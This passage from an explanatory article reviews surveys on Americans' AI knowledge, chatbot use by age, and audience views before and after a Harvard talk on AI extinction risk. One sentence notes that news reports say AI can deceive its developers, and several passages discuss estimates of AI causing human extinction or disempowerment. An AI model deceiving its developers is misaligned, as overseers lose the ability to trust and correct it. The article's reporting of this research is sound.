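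The Rutgers survey from the summer of 2026 found the same gap between what people think they know about AI and what they know. Respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average. Random guessing would have scored 50% if "accurate" and "inaccurate" were the only answers. Yet 59% of Americans thought they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Among daily users, 82% thought so, but daily users averaged 49% on the 12 statements.

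Daily users in that survey were also about as likely to be worried about AI as adults overall, with 48% of daily users saying they were worried, compared with half of all adults. The share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% in less than two years, while the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%.

Tully and colleagues' research is a partial exception. In one of their studies, 1,000 people took a 17-question test about how AI works and how people use it. High scorers were less afraid of AI's effect on humanity and thought it more capable, which supports the industry's view. But scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in fear, and high scorers were also slightly less interested in using AI. Tully and colleagues argue that this is because people feel awe when a machine does something that seems to need human qualities, such as writing a poem, and those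 who know how the machine does it find it less magical. Teaching people about AI could therefore reduce both their fear and their enthusiasm.

### Young adults and the spread of use

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, found that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots and 31% were extremely or very confident in their ability to use them, more than in any other age group. If use lowered concern by much, these young adults should be among the least worried, but McClain and Park showed that concern has risen fastest in this group. The next table compares the change in chatbot use between Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys with the change in the share who were more concerned than excited.

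| Age | Chatbot users, 2024 | Chatbot users, 2026 | Change in use | Change in concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | +11 points | +16 points |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | +20 points | +4 points |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | +17 points | −9 points |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | +11 points | 0 |

The increases in use are approximate. People aged 50 to 64 fit the industry's claim, because many of them started using chatbots while their concern fell. People aged 30 to 49 started using chatbots even faster and became, if anything, slightly more concerned.

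These trends don't contradict the ChatGPT experiment. If starting to use a chatbot made someone 10 percentage points less likely to be concerned, the 11% of young adults who started in two years would lower the group's concern by only about 1 point, which a poll couldn't detect. Concern instead rose by 16 points, so using chatbots may calm people a little, but it has much less influence on opinion than whatever has worried the young, such as the job market.

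Experience with AI can also be a reason for concern. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 25% of adults under 30 thought chatbots helped their creativity and 20% thought chatbots hurt it. Counting only chatbot users, about three in ten of those under 30 thought chatbots hurt their creativity, compared with about one in eleven of those aged 65 and over.

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland before ChatGPT's release and about 1,500 after it, and found that people there had also become less willing to accept the use of AI.

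### A talk on extinction at Harvard

Learning about AI can also mean hearing the argument that it is dangerous. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute public talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event.

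The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered both before and after. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and their average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Afterwards, 29 people gave a higher answer, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same answer.

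People who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates most, by an average of 12 points. Of those 15 people, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among people who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate and 2 lowered it, but 2 people are too few to show that experts found the case unconvincing.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and most of them were already far more worried than the public. Kestin and Soares had no control group, such as people who answered both surveys but went to a different lecture, so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the wish to agree with a speaker or the effect of sitting among worried people. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who disagreed with Soares were more likely to leave early, the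 rise is exaggerated. Soares was also both the speaker and one of the paper's two authors. The result is still believable for newcomers, since people often move towards a case they are hearing for the first time, but its size could be very different for an ordinary audience.

### Why the findings differ

Selection explains part of the disagreement, since people who already view AI more favorably are more likely to use it. In YouGov's poll, regular users were about 35 points less negative about AI's effect on society than non-users. In the experiment, which randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT or not, the group that used it was 7.5 points more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. The questions differed, and months of use could change opinions more than half an hour does, but the comparison suggests that much of the gap between users and non-users existed before the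 users tried AI.

The kind of knowledge also matters. People who use a chatbot learn what it can do for them, which gives them a reason to relax, while people who follow the news about AI may learn that it can deceive its developers, which gives them a reason to worry. Daily users don't necessarily know much about such risks, and Bryson Gillette found that high scorers used AI about as often as everyone else.

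The remaining differences depend on whether a question is about chatbots or superhuman AI. Experts were enthusiastic when Pew asked about AI in daily life. But in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares cite, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, and the average was 16.2%. A researcher can look forward to AI that speeds up her work and still think a later system has a 5% chance of ending in disaster.

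Many ordinary people with high test scores seem to make the same distinction. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 91% of high scorers called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 79% called extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, so at least 70% gave both answers.
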